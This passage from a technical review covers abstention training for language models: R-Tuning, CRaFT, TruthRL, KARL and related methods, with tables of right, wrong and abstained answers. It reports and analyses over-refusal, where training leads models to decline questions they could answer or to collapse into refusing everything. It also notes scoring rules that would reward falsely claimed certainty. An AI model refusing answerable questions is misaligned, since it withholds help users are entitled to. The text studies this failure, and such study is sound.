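| Knowledge-weighted, marker after the answer | 26 right, 31 wrong | 15 right, 40 wrong | 60 right, 29 wrong |
| Knowledge-weighted, marker instead of the answer | 21 right, 16 wrong | 8 right, 12 wrong | 53 right, 19 wrong |

In the paper's preferred version, the marker comes after the answer, so the model can decide whether to add it once it has produced most of its response. Some evidence supports this, since putting the marker before the answer raised the share of right answers with a needless marker to 27%, 45% and 16%. But if each unmarked error loses one point, replacing the answer scores better than adding the marker on all three datasets. R-Tuning also scores better than the paper's preferred version on HaluEval and MedQA. The advantage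 of adding the marker is that the user still sees the doubtful answer and may be able to check it.

The weighted model did poorly on questions that have no answer. On SelfAware, which mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, it flagged 42% of the answerable ones and only 16% of the unanswerable ones. Its training had taught it to flag obscure facts, not to notice when a question can't be answered.

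### How many right answers the refusals cost

Refusal-aware tuning looks best when researchers report accuracy only on the questions a model chooses to answer. Zhang and colleagues trained LLaMA-13B to refuse questions it had got wrong. On ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions, it was then right on 87% of the questions it answered, compared with 67% after ordinary fine-tuning on every reference answer. But it answered only 44% of the questions, so it got about 38% of all the questions right, while the ordinary model got 67%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the smaller LLaMA-7B answered fewer than 10% of the questions after refusal training and got about 4% of all the questions right, compared with 33% after ordinary fine-tuning.

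Cheng and colleagues measured over-refusal in Llama-2-7B-chat. Before training, the model got 45.05% of their TriviaQA test questions right in all ten samples. After training, it answered 28.57% of the test questions correctly and 6.00% wrongly. It declined more than two-fifths of the questions it had previously got right in all ten samples, or 19.24% of the whole test set.

In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) describe this as a fall in accuracy from 45.05% to 28.57%. The real fall was probably larger, because the first figure leaves out questions the model usually but not always got right. Zhu and colleagues measured the same model's ordinary accuracy on TriviaQA at 54.0%. The 19.24% is probably too low as well, because Cheng and colleagues counted a refusal as correct even if the model had answered the question correctly nine times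 out of ten.

When Llama was trained on labels made from Mistral's answers, it got only 18.35% of the questions right. With labels made from Baichuan's answers, it got 8.85%. Both sets contained more refusals than the set made from Llama's own answers, which partly explains the low scores. In general, the larger the share of "I don't know" targets, the more often the model declined.

Preference training recovered some of the lost answers. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned the model on half the data, then collected its responses to the other half and trained it to prefer a correct answer over "I don't know" for known questions, and "I don't know" over a wrong answer for unknown ones. Correct answers rose to 39.30%, but refusals of unknown questions fell from 46.19% to 38.59%, so part of the gain came from the model answering more often whether or not it knew the answer.

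A more recent rerun shows how much the downside of R-Tuning depends on the test. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used R-Tuning as a baseline for a reinforcement learning method, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions (NQ). The "before" columns show results for the original model when it was told to abstain if unsure. R-Tuning scores better than the original model when the penalty for each wrong answer is above the value in the last column.

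| Test | Right before | Right after | Wrong before | Wrong after | Abstained after | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 38.7% | 24.8% | 55.3% | 18.4% | 56.8% | 0.4 |
| TriviaQA | 71.6% | 55.4% | 27.1% | 8.7% | 35.9% | 0.9 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 55.8% | 27.9% | 43.9% | 6.5% | 65.6% | 0.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 81.7% | 10.3% | 18.0% | 1.9% | 87.8% | 4.4 |

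On Natural Questions, the trade-off is worthwhile for anyone who minds errors even moderately. On ARC-Challenge, the model declined nearly every question. Its right answers fell by 87% and its wrong ones by 89%, and its selective risk barely moved, from 18% to 16%, so its refusals had almost nothing to do with whether it knew the answer. ARC-Challenge is multiple choice and the training questions were not, so the model may have been reacting to the unfamiliar format.

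Zhang and colleagues were more optimistic about unfamiliar questions. They called refusal a "meta-skill" that carries over to new tasks, partly because R-Tuning declined 87% to 99% of the items in three sets of unanswerable questions. But a model that declined everything would score 100% on those sets, so the result doesn't show whether R-Tuning can tell which questions to decline.

Retrieved documents can make over-refusal worse. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave models search results along with each question. When all the documents were irrelevant, the models often declined questions they could answer without them, and R-Tuning increased this over-refusal. Fine-tuning on examples that included both helpful and unhelpful documents reduced it. A developer who plans to attach a search tool should therefore include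 search results in the training examples.

### Similar questions with opposite targets

Zhu and colleagues trace over-refusal to two problems with the training examples. The first, which they call static conflict, occurs when the model represents two questions in nearly the same way, but the training target is an answer for one and "I don't know" for the other. For example, the model might know the capital of one small country but not that of its neighbor. If its internal representations of the two questions are almost identical, training pulls the same representation toward both targets.

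Suppose a model can't distinguish ten questions, and six have "I don't know" as the target. It fits the examples best by giving "I don't know" a probability of 60% on all ten. If it then always produces its most likely response, it declines all ten, including the four it knew. A fixed refusal can be the most likely response even with a probability below 50%, for example when "I don't know" has 40% and two possible answers have 30% each.

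To measure the conflict, Zhu and colleagues matched each "I don't know" example with the most similar question among those that kept their answers. They counted a conflict if the cosine similarity of the two representations (1 for vectors pointing the same way) exceeded a threshold. Even with a threshold of 0.97, conflicts were common across several models and datasets. They became much rarer when the researchers selected examples by the model's certainty as well as its correctness.

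### Labels that go stale during training

The other problem, dynamic conflict, is that a question may become answerable partway through training while its target is still "I don't know".

To see how often this happens, Zhu and colleagues briefly fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 MMLU questions it already answered correctly with high confidence, then retested it on the full set. Before fine-tuning, the model had given the correct option a probability below one half on 5,175 questions. That probability rose on 3,571 of them, or 69%. The fine-tuning taught the model no new facts, so the gain probably came from better use of what it already knew.

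The 69% overstates how many labels go stale because it includes any rise, even from 10% to 11%, and a question that improves so little should usually still be declined. On TriviaQA, where the researchers counted right answers in ten samples, only 12% to 23% of the weak questions improved. Ten samples are too few to show small changes reliably, which may explain part of the difference. Reinforcement learning can avoid stale labels by sampling new answers as training proceeds.

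### Choosing examples to avoid both conflicts

Their method, CRaFT, uses the rehearsal to decide which examples to leave out:

1. Measure the model's correctness and certainty on every question. For open questions, correctness is the share of ten samples that are right, and certainty is the average similarity in meaning between the samples.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on questions it already knows well, and measure its correctness again.
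3. Put the questions above a correctness cut-off in the "answer" pool. Put those below it in the "decline" pool only if their correctness fell in the rehearsal, and discard the rest.
4. From the "answer" pool, keep the questions with the highest certainty. From the "decline" pool, keep those with the lowest.
5. Change the targets in the "decline" pool to "I don't know", and fine-tune the original model on both pools.

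As printed, the rule in step 3 would discard the clearest examples of ignorance, because correctness can't fall on a question the model already gets wrong in all ten samples. A caption in the paper describes discarding only questions whose correctness rose, which makes more sense. In step 4, questions that the model gets wrong with high certainty, such as which planet is hottest, are the last to enter the "decline" pool, so the model gets little training on its most misleading errors.

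Zhu and colleagues compared CRaFT with R-Tuning-style selection by correctness alone. Both methods used four "I don't know" examples for every example with an answer. The table gives the percentages of right and wrong answers for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained it on MMLU questions for the first two rows and TriviaQA questions for the last two.

| Test | Before training | Correctness only | CRaFT |
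|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 66.8 right, 33.1 wrong | 63.9 right, 21.6 wrong | 53.3 right, 9.6 wrong |
| ARC-Challenge | 80.6 right, 19.5 wrong | 79.4 right, 16.2 wrong | 74.1 right, 12.7 wrong |
| TriviaQA | 66.8 right, 33.2 wrong | 45.4 right, 13.2 wrong | 43.5 right, 10.9 wrong |
| Natural Questions | 40.3 right, 59.7 wrong | 17.2 right, 25.6 wrong | 19.0 right, 27.5 wrong |

CRaFT is meant to reduce over-refusal, but on three of the four tests it gave fewer right answers than the simpler method. On MMLU it declined about 37% of the questions, compared with about 15% for the simpler method. It did improve the ratio of right answers to wrong ones.

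Whether that is progress depends on the penalty for errors. The researchers' own measure, the Truthful Helpfulness Score, works out to

right answers − wrong answers × (right before training ÷ wrong before training).

This is the familiar scoring rule with the penalty λ set to the original model's ratio of right to wrong answers. The answer threshold then equals the model's original accuracy. On MMLU the penalty is about 2, and CRaFT scores 34.0, compared with 20.4 for the version trained on correctness alone. CRaFT scores higher on MMLU whenever the penalty is above about 0.9. On TriviaQA with a penalty of 1, the original model scores higher than either trained version.

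Both conflicts probably contribute to over-refusal, but their importance seems to vary with the model and the data. For Llama 3 on MMLU, selecting by certainty and filtering by the rehearsal each helped, and combining them helped more. On TriviaQA, selecting by certainty without the rehearsal filter did worse than using correctness alone. For Llama 2 on MMLU, adding the rehearsal filter slightly lowered the score.

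The order of training stages can also change the result. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) combines CRaFT with a separate method that trains models to decline harmful requests. When safety training came first, the models lost much of their general ability and gave fewer correct answers. Training with CRaFT first avoided both problems.

### Training on facts the model doesn't know

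The training targets for questions the model should answer can also cause errors. In 2024, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on facts it didn't know made it hallucinate more. The Llama 3 developers cite this work to support their principle that post-training should teach a model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 8,000 questions it consistently got right and 8,000 it never got right. Accuracy on other questions it had consistently got right reached 93% in the first pass or two through the training data, while the model was learning the format, then fell by about 15 points as it memorized the unknown facts. Without the unknown facts in training, accuracy finished at 96%.

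Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar things, so that learning about an invented place called "Bergadena" can corrupt what a model knows about Milan. They taught models which countries contained various invented places, some with realistic names like Bergadena and others with random codes. After 10,000 new facts, accuracy on real places had dropped by 10 points with realistic names and 2 with codes. After a million, the drop was 39 points with realistic names and no more than 4 with codes. A common explanation for the damage is that such training teaches models to answer even when they have no basis for an answer. But that habit should do equal damage in both versions, since both reward answering without prior knowledge.

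This is good evidence about facts the model once learned, but weaker evidence about facts it never learned, where a habit of answering could still matter. Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the reference answers to Natural Questions, with no refusals in the training data. Abstentions fell from 32.5% of the test questions to none, while right answers rose from 23.0% to 30.1% and wrong answers from 44.5% to 69.9%. Katie Kang and colleagues reported in 2024 that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions with answers much like the targets for unfamiliar examples in their training data. Models trained on targets that look invented make up answers, while those trained on "I don't know" decline.

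Developers who want to add facts can limit the damage. Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the output probabilities of a frozen earlier copy of the model. The model still learned nearly all the new facts, and the loss on old ones shrank from about 15 points to 2. When new facts aren't needed, developers can update only the model's attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text. The model then learns the format but almost none of the new facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that adding a small number of known facts late in training also helps.

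The simplest precaution in abstention training is to use the model's own correct answers as targets, as Cheng and colleagues did, because these contain nothing new to the model. R-Tuning's main version and the knowledge-weighted method both keep the reference answer in front of the warning, so they do train the model on unknown facts, though the knowledge-weighted method gives those examples only a sixth of the full weight. It isn't certain that leaving out unknown facts helps. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* compared ordinary fine-tuning with fine-tuning only on questions the model already knew. The restricted version was slightly more accurate on SciQ (63.9% against 62.7%) but less accurate on HaluEval (29.5% against 31.0%) and MedQA (17.2% against 20.4%).

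## Rewarding abstention in reinforcement learning, and the collapse into refusing everything

Reinforcement learning uses a scoring rule instead of the fixed targets of fine-tuning. It samples new answers from the model throughout training, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so the result depends heavily on the rule. Some rules train a model never to abstain, and others have led models to refuse every question, including ones they could answer.

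### How group-relative training works

Most work on abstention uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. Each question goes through four steps:

1. Sample a group of G answers from the current model.
2. Give each answer a reward, r.
3. Turn each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation: A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
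4. Adjust the model so that answers with positive advantages become more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, with a limit on the size of each update.

The training objective also includes a small penalty, the KL penalty, meant to keep the model's output probabilities from drifting too far from the original model's.

An answer's advantage depends on the rewards of the other answers in its group. If all G rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

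Suppose a model gives eight responses to a question: one right answer, two abstentions and five wrong answers. The table shows the advantages under a right-or-wrong reward and under a ternary reward, which has a separate value for each of the three types of response.

| Reward | Right answer | Each abstention | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 1, anything else 0 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
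| Right +1, abstention 0, wrong −1 | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 |

The right-or-wrong reward gives an abstention the same score as an error. When a group contains both abstentions and a right answer, the abstentions score below the group's average and have negative advantages. Advantages in a group always sum to zero, so the answers have a positive total, and the model becomes more inclined to answer. If the group contains no right answer, all the rewards are equal and the model doesn't change, so this reward never makes abstention more likely.

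Gao and colleagues saw this happen when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions with a right-or-wrong reward. Abstentions fell from 6.0% of the test questions to none. Right answers rose from 38.7% to 56.3%, but the other 43.7% of the answers were wrong.

The ternary reward scores an abstention above a wrong answer, even when no sample is right. In a group with one abstention and seven wrong answers, the abstention has an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.38.

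### What the ternary reward achieved

*TruthRL* tests this reward on models with up to 70 billion parameters. The main experiments train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with up to 50 web pages each. A larger Llama model grades the answers. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG's test questions, with the web pages supplied.

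| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Fine-tuning on reference answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0.0% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Ternary reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Per hundred questions, the model trained with the ternary reward gave about 4 fewer right answers and 20 fewer wrong ones than the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward. That is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a fifth of the credit for a right one. It also gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the original model, so it was better than the original at any penalty.

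The web pages probably account for the gain in right answers, since they let the model learn to find answers it didn't already know. Without them, right answers on CRAG fell from 40.1% to 38.7% for Llama and from 30.6% to 24.9% for Qwen. Wrong answers still fell, from 44.5% to 16.3% for Llama and from 48.1% to 8.7% for Qwen.

The model trained with the ternary reward also did well on unfamiliar tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it abstained on 2.7% of the problems and got 84.6% right, slightly more than before training. R-Tuning, which had made models decline nearly everything on some unfamiliar tests, led the same original model to abstain on 91.3% of the GSM8K problems.

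*TruthRL* also tries rewards of −0.5 and +0.5 for abstaining, instead of the neutral 0, while keeping +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Shifting and rescaling each set of rewards so that an abstention scores 0 and a right answer scores 1 gives the equivalent penalty for a wrong answer.

| Reward for abstaining | Equivalent penalty | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1/3 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
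| 0 | 1 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 3 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The paper concludes that the neutral value is best, but its main score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1. If the penalty is raised to 3, the model trained with +0.5 scores 3.1 and the neutral one scores −1.6. The reward used in training should therefore reflect how much harm errors will do in use.

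Sampling fresh answers throughout training also seems to help. The same study tested direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and collected new pairs after each round. Wrong answers on CRAG fell from 43.7% to 29.5% over three further rounds, then rose to 33.9% in the fourth. No round did as well as the ternary reward with continuous sampling.

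### The abstention trap

Gao and colleagues had more trouble with the ternary reward. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions, abstentions rose quickly and correct answers fell early in every run. With the smallest batch size, 64 questions per update, the model soon abstained on everything. Every group then contained eight identical rewards, so the advantages were all zero and learning stopped.

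They call this the abstention trap and trace it to groups that contain only errors and abstentions. Among the groups that affect abstention, these were the most common at the start of training. In such a group, an abstention always has a positive advantage if it earns a higher reward than an error, however small the difference. If a model starts out getting most questions wrong, training therefore pushes it strongly toward abstaining before it has had much chance to improve its answers.

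Their method, KARL, changes the reward according to whether the group contains a right answer.

| Group | Right answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one right answer | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| No right answer | none | +1 | −1 |

This reward still favors abstaining in groups that contain only errors and abstentions, so Gao and colleagues use it in two stages. For the first half of training, they apply it to half the questions and a right-or-wrong reward to the rest. The right-or-wrong reward does not encourage abstaining, while the new reward keeps the model from ceasing to abstain altogether. In the second half, they use the new reward on every question to turn the remaining errors into abstentions.

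The next table compares KARL with the KARL paper's own version of the ternary reward, both used to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions only. KARL scores higher if the penalty for an error is below the value in the last column.

| Test | Ternary reward | KARL | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 34.9% right, 11.5% wrong | 42.7% right, 16.7% wrong | 1.5 |
| TriviaQA | 61.4% right, 6.3% wrong | 67.9% right, 8.6% wrong | 2.8 |
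| BioASQ | 39.0% right, 4.0% wrong | 57.7% right, 9.5% wrong | 3.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 71.9% right, 10.0% wrong | 80.0% right, 10.9% wrong | 9.0 |

KARL gave more right answers than the ternary reward on all four tests, but also more wrong ones. It is clearly better for a developer who considers an error about as bad as a right answer is good. If errors are three times as bad, the ternary reward is better on Natural Questions and slightly better on TriviaQA. The case for KARL is weaker with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the two methods break even when an error is between about 0.8 and 1.6 times as bad as a right answer is good.

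The first stage, with its right-or-wrong rewards, may account for most of the improvement. When Gao and colleagues skipped it and used the new reward throughout, the Llama model got 36.0% of Natural Questions right and 14.0% wrong. At a penalty of 1, that is slightly worse than the ternary reward, although the new reward did better on BioASQ and ARC-Challenge. They didn't try following the first stage with the ordinary ternary reward, which would show how much the new reward adds.

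The balance in the first stage matters too. When right-or-wrong rewards were used on all the questions, the model stopped abstaining, so the second stage had no abstentions to reward. The model finished with 55.5% right and 44.5% wrong.

### When one right answer makes a question "known"

KARL treats a question as known if a single sample is right. Gao and colleagues used groups of eight in their main experiments. If the model answers every time and has a chance p of being right, the chance that the question counts as known is

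1 − (1 − p)^G.

If the model gets a question right only 10% of the time, the chance of at least one correct answer in a group is 57% with eight samples and 81% with sixteen. So in more than half of these groups, KARL penalizes an abstention as heavily as an error, even though a guess would be wrong 90% of the time.

The rule also implies a threshold for answering. Suppose the other seven samples in a group are all answers, each correct with probability p. An abstention earns +1 if they are all wrong and −1 otherwise, for an average of 2(1 − p)^7 − 1. An answer earns 2p − 1 on average. Before normalization, answering is therefore better when p > (1 − p)^7, which means p above about 20%. The ternary reward's threshold is 50%. A lower threshold would be expected to produce KARL's extra right and wrong answers even if the model were no better at judging what it knows.

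However, the threshold depends on how often the model already abstains. If the other seven samples are all abstentions, another abstention is certain to earn +1, while an answer earns +1 only if it is right. Frequent abstention can therefore reinforce itself, even on a question the model could usually answer. This may be why the reward did poorly without the first stage.

Larger groups should lower the threshold, to about 13% with sixteen samples, and groups of four should raise it to 32%. The results only partly match this prediction, since the share of abstentions fell from 56.8% with four samples to 40.6% with eight, but was 42.2% with sixteen.

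*REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same test to groups of sixteen responses. The model reasons, judges its own reasoning in a short "reflection", and then answers or abstains. If any of the sixteen final answers is right, the abstention part of the reward gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for an abstention. If none is right, an abstention earns +1. Right answers also earn a separate, larger reward.

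They trained Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K and tested the parts of the reward separately. Without the reflection reward, adding the abstention reward cut wrong answers from about 15% to 9% of the test problems, while right answers fell only from 84.6% to 84.3%. This is good evidence that an abstention reward can remove errors with little loss of right answers when the model gets most questions right.

The full method did less well on MATH, a harder set that the model hadn't trained on. The model answered 83.5% of the problems and got 50.9% of all the problems right, which leaves about 33% wrong. To check its refusals, Huang and colleagues drew 64 samples for each question and counted the question as beyond the model only if none was right. By this standard, 78% of its refusals were justified, and it refused 66% of the questions it should have. But the standard has the same weakness as the reward. A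 question the model gets right 2% of the time has about a 73% chance of counting as within its ability, so refusing it would usually count as a mistake.

### How refusal spreads to questions the model can answer

The abstention trap explains why training pushes a model to abstain on questions it usually gets wrong. Abstaining is the right response to those questions, but it is harmful when the model also stops answering questions it usually gets right. In August 2026, Che and colleagues published a theory of how this happens.

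In their simulations, half the questions are easy, with a 90% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. Suppose the penalty for an error is 4.5, which puts the answer threshold at 4.5/5.5, or 0.82. Answering an easy question earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 4.5 = 0.45 on average, and answering a hard one earns 0.2 − 0.8 × 4.5 = −3.4.

| Policy | Average score per question |
|---|---|
| Answer everything | −1.475 |
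| Abstain on everything | 0 |
| Answer only the easy questions | +0.225 |

A rational agent that could tell easy questions from hard ones would answer only the easy ones, but a model that learns by small adjustments may never reach that behavior. If it can't yet tell the two apart well, any change that makes it refuse hard questions also makes it refuse easy ones. Answering the hard questions loses far more reward than answering the easy ones gains, so training pushes the model toward refusing both.

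Che and colleagues show that, within the class of models they analyze, this collapse needs three conditions:

- Answering every question loses score on average, which means that the model's average accuracy on the training questions is below the answer threshold.
- The decision to answer depends on a limited internal signal that the questions share, so that lessons from one carry over to others.
- Abstention is an action the model samples during training.

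If the model could separately adjust its willingness to answer each question, it would settle close to the right decision on each. With an error penalty of 1, the threshold in the example drops to 0.5, below the average accuracy of 0.55, and the simulated model does not collapse.

The KL penalty might seem to guard against all this, since a model that refuses everything is very different from the original. To see why it fails, let a be the probability of answering a question, and let v be the log-odds, ln(a/(1 − a)), with v₀ its value in the original model. Let m be the average score from answering, (1 + λ)p − λ, and β the weight on the KL penalty. The combined push on v is

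a(1 − a) × [m − β(v − v₀)].

The first term in the brackets comes from the reward and the second from the KL penalty. Both are multiplied by a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. So as the model stops answering, the reward and the penalty that pulls it back toward the original model both have less effect.

The two forces eventually balance, but too late to help, because the model has almost stopped answering by then. With m = −0.5 and β = 0.01, they balance when v is 50 below its starting value and the odds of answering have shrunk by a factor of e^50. Rewarding the model for keeping its outputs varied, a common way to prevent premature convergence, fails for the same reason. Measuring the KL divergence in the other direction would preserve a small but useful rate of answering, because the penalty for never answering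 would be infinite.

During the collapse, a developer who watched only the average reward would see steady progress, even as the share of easy questions the model answers fell toward zero. In the example, a model that goes from answering everything to refusing everything raises its average score from −1.475 to 0, which is 87% of the way to the best possible score. Che and colleagues show that the shortfall below zero shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time.

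The collapse need not be permanent. The model keeps getting slightly better at separating easy questions from hard ones, and the easy ones can eventually lead it to start answering again. But it learns about its answers only when it gives some, so recovery can take a very long time. In one set of simulations, the model still answered nothing after 10,000 units of training time, while the best policy for the same signal would have answered 47% of the questions.

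### Why a larger penalty can have no effect

GRPO's division by the standard deviation causes a further problem when answers are rare. Suppose a group of sixteen contains fifteen abstentions, each scoring 0, and one wrong answer, scoring −λ. The mean is −λ/16, so the wrong answer is 15λ/16 below it. The standard deviation is λ√15/16. Dividing one by the other gives an advantage of

−15/√15 = −√15 ≈ −3.87,

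and λ has disappeared. An error has the same advantage whether the penalty is 1 or 100. By the same arithmetic, a single right answer has an advantage of +√15.

When a group rarely contains more than one answer, the model therefore learns to answer a question more often if its answers are right more than half the time. The effective threshold is 1/2, even if the developer set λ = 4.5 to get a threshold of 0.82. Training then pushes the model to answer questions on which its accuracy is between 50% and 82%, although answering them lowers its average score under the rule.

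At higher rates of answering, the penalty still counts and pushes the other way. On these questions the model tends to settle where the two effects cancel, at an answer rate roughly proportional to 1/G, so the rate depends on the group size G and hardly at all on the penalty. Che and colleagues trained only a four-parameter component that chooses between answering and abstaining, and confirmed on real questions that the size of the penalty stops mattering once answers are rare enough. Penalties of 1, 4 and 9 then had the same effect.

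Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation keeps the intended threshold but doesn't prevent the collapse. DAPO, a popular variant, discards groups whose rewards are all equal and samples more questions, but this doesn't prevent the collapse either. Che and colleagues prove that discarding and resampling leaves the reward's expected contribution to the training update unchanged per answer sampled.

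The same arithmetic may explain why a search agent, a model that looks for evidence before answering, learned to refuse almost every question. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed reward for refusing. With a refusal reward of only 0.05, the agent refused 99.9% of the test questions. With no refusal reward, it learned to get 49% right. A reward of 0.05 should make refusing worthwhile only if the chance of being right is below 5%. But if a group contains one refusal and otherwise only errors, the refusal's advantage is √(G − 1) whether its reward is 0.05 or 1. Such groups were probably common early in training, before the agent had learned to search.

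Starting with a more capable agent prevented the collapse. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 examples of successful searching, a refusal reward of 0.2 led to a refusal rate of 24%, and larger rewards raised the rate gradually.

Their method, AWA-RL, sets the refusal reward for each question at 1 − p^γ, where p is the model's success rate before abstention training and γ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. Answering is worthwhile above a success rate of 50% if γ is 1, and above about 25% if γ is 0.2. The method also lowers the refusal reward if the model refuses more often than expected across a batch, and raises it if the model refuses too little. This counteracts runaway refusal, but it can't correct a model that already refuses everything, because the rewards within each group would still be equal.

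AWA-RL avoided the collapse even without the preliminary fine-tuning. With that fine-tuning and γ = 0.2, the agent answered 52.9% of questions correctly and 27.9% incorrectly, compared with 48.8% and 27.3% for a fixed refusal reward of 0.2. This advantage mostly disappeared at more cautious settings. With γ = 0.5, AWA-RL got 48.4% right and 21.0% wrong, while a fixed reward of 0.4 gave 46.9% and 19.3%.

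### The collapse in real models

To test their theory on language models, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B three times on a mixture of questions it usually got right and ones it usually got wrong. They chose the mixture so that answering every question would lose points. The model had to begin each response with one of two tokens, one for answering and one for refusing, so they could measure the exact probability of each. Their training method subtracts the mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which rules out normalization as the cause of any collapse.

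They then measured how likely the model was to answer 500 easy questions that it hadn't trained on. In all three runs, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. But the model could still produce the right answers throughout training, and was correct 94% to 97% of the time when the researchers forced it to answer.

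In a control experiment, the researchers repeated each run with the same questions, random choices and KL penalty, but removed the reward signal from the hard questions. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000, so the reward signal from the hard questions had caused the model to refuse the easy ones in the original runs. By the end of the collapsed runs, the reward was no longer changing the model and the KL penalty was barely changing it, as the theory predicts.

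A single run with the larger Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed, even though this model was more cautious to begin with. When allowed to abstain, it at first answered only about half of the questions it could answer. By step 10 it had almost stopped answering the easy questions, and the median probability stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 steps. In the control run from the same starting point, the probability rose to 0.93 within ten steps.

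Between steps 6,300 and 7,900, the 7B model partly recovered. Its median probability of answering returned to 1.0, but the average was only 0.65, so it still refused many easy questions. A developer would have to train for a long time to see such a recovery. One pass through KARL's 19,200 training questions takes only 300 steps at a batch size of 64, though a step may change the model more in one experiment than in another.

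### Why some ternary rewards work

This collapse is not inevitable if the ternary reward worked as well as *TruthRL* reports. Che and colleagues see no contradiction between that success and the collapse. *TruthRL* used a penalty of 1, for which the intended threshold is already 1/2, so normalization can't move it. Che and colleagues also suggest that answering everything may not have lowered the score on *TruthRL*'s training questions, particularly with web pages to help.

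The published results support this explanation for Llama with web pages. Before training, the model got 48.8% of CRAG's test questions right and 43.5% wrong, so at a penalty of 1 its answers gained slightly more score than they lost. The explanation fits Qwen without web pages less well. That model started with 30.6% right and 48.1% wrong, so its answers lost score overall, yet after training it still answered about a third of the questions. Gao and colleagues also started with a model that was wrong more often than right, and their ternary reward led to total refusal only with the smallest batches. A training set on which answering loses score seems to make collapse a risk but not a certainty. Some models may distinguish easy questions from hard ones well enough to avoid collapse, and larger batches may give them time to do so.

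The theory could also explain why *TruthRL* failed when a simple rule graded the answers. The published scores imply that the trained model got essentially no questions right, got 3.6% wrong, and abstained on the other 96.4%. A strict grader that rejects right answers could push the measured accuracy on a set of questions below the threshold even if the model's true accuracy is above it.

Training questions that are too easy can cause the opposite problem, too little abstention. When Gao and colleagues trained KARL on questions that the original model got right about 90% of the time, it barely learned to abstain. On Natural Questions, it abstained on 0.5% of the test questions and got 51.0% wrong. Questions that the original model got right about 10% of the time worked nearly as well as their ordinary training set, which suggests that KARL's first stage gives some protection against collapse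 on hard questions.

The evidence for the theory is still narrow. The live tests used two models from one family, short factual questions, and training sets designed to meet the conditions for collapse. They also made the model choose between answering and refusing in its first token. Che and colleagues haven't tested models that can reason first or phrase a refusal in their own words, as most of the other studies allow. Their proofs also don't fully cover an ordinary language model, because it uses the same parameters to decide whether to answer and to write the answer. The experiments show that the collapse can happen in such a model, but not how often it would happen in ordinary training. As a remedy, Che and colleagues propose making the model answer every question and state its confidence during training, and applying the threshold only when the model is in use.

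## Training a stated confidence or a separate selector instead of a refusal

With the remedy Che and colleagues propose, a model can't collapse into refusing everything, because it can't refuse during training. Training doesn't use the penalty for errors either, so a medical service and a quiz app could run the same model with different confidence thresholds, whereas a ternary reward builds one penalty into the model. The remedy only works if the model reports its confidence accurately, so the main problem is how to train the model to do that.

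### Scoring a confidence

Let c be the confidence the model reports, between 0 and 1, and let Y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Che and colleagues score the confidence by 1 − (Y − c)², which is one minus the Brier score of a single answer. If the chance of being right is p, the average score is

p[1 − (1 − c)²] + (1 − p)(1 − c²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)².

Only the last term depends on c. It is zero when c equals p and lowers the score otherwise, so the model does best to report its true chance of being right. For an answer with a 70% chance, the averages are:

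| Reported confidence | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Some natural alternatives, such as 1 − |Y − c|, lack it. Under that score, the same answer would earn 0.58 on average if the model reported 70% confidence and 0.70 if it reported 100%, so the model would learn to claim certainty whenever it was more likely right than wrong.

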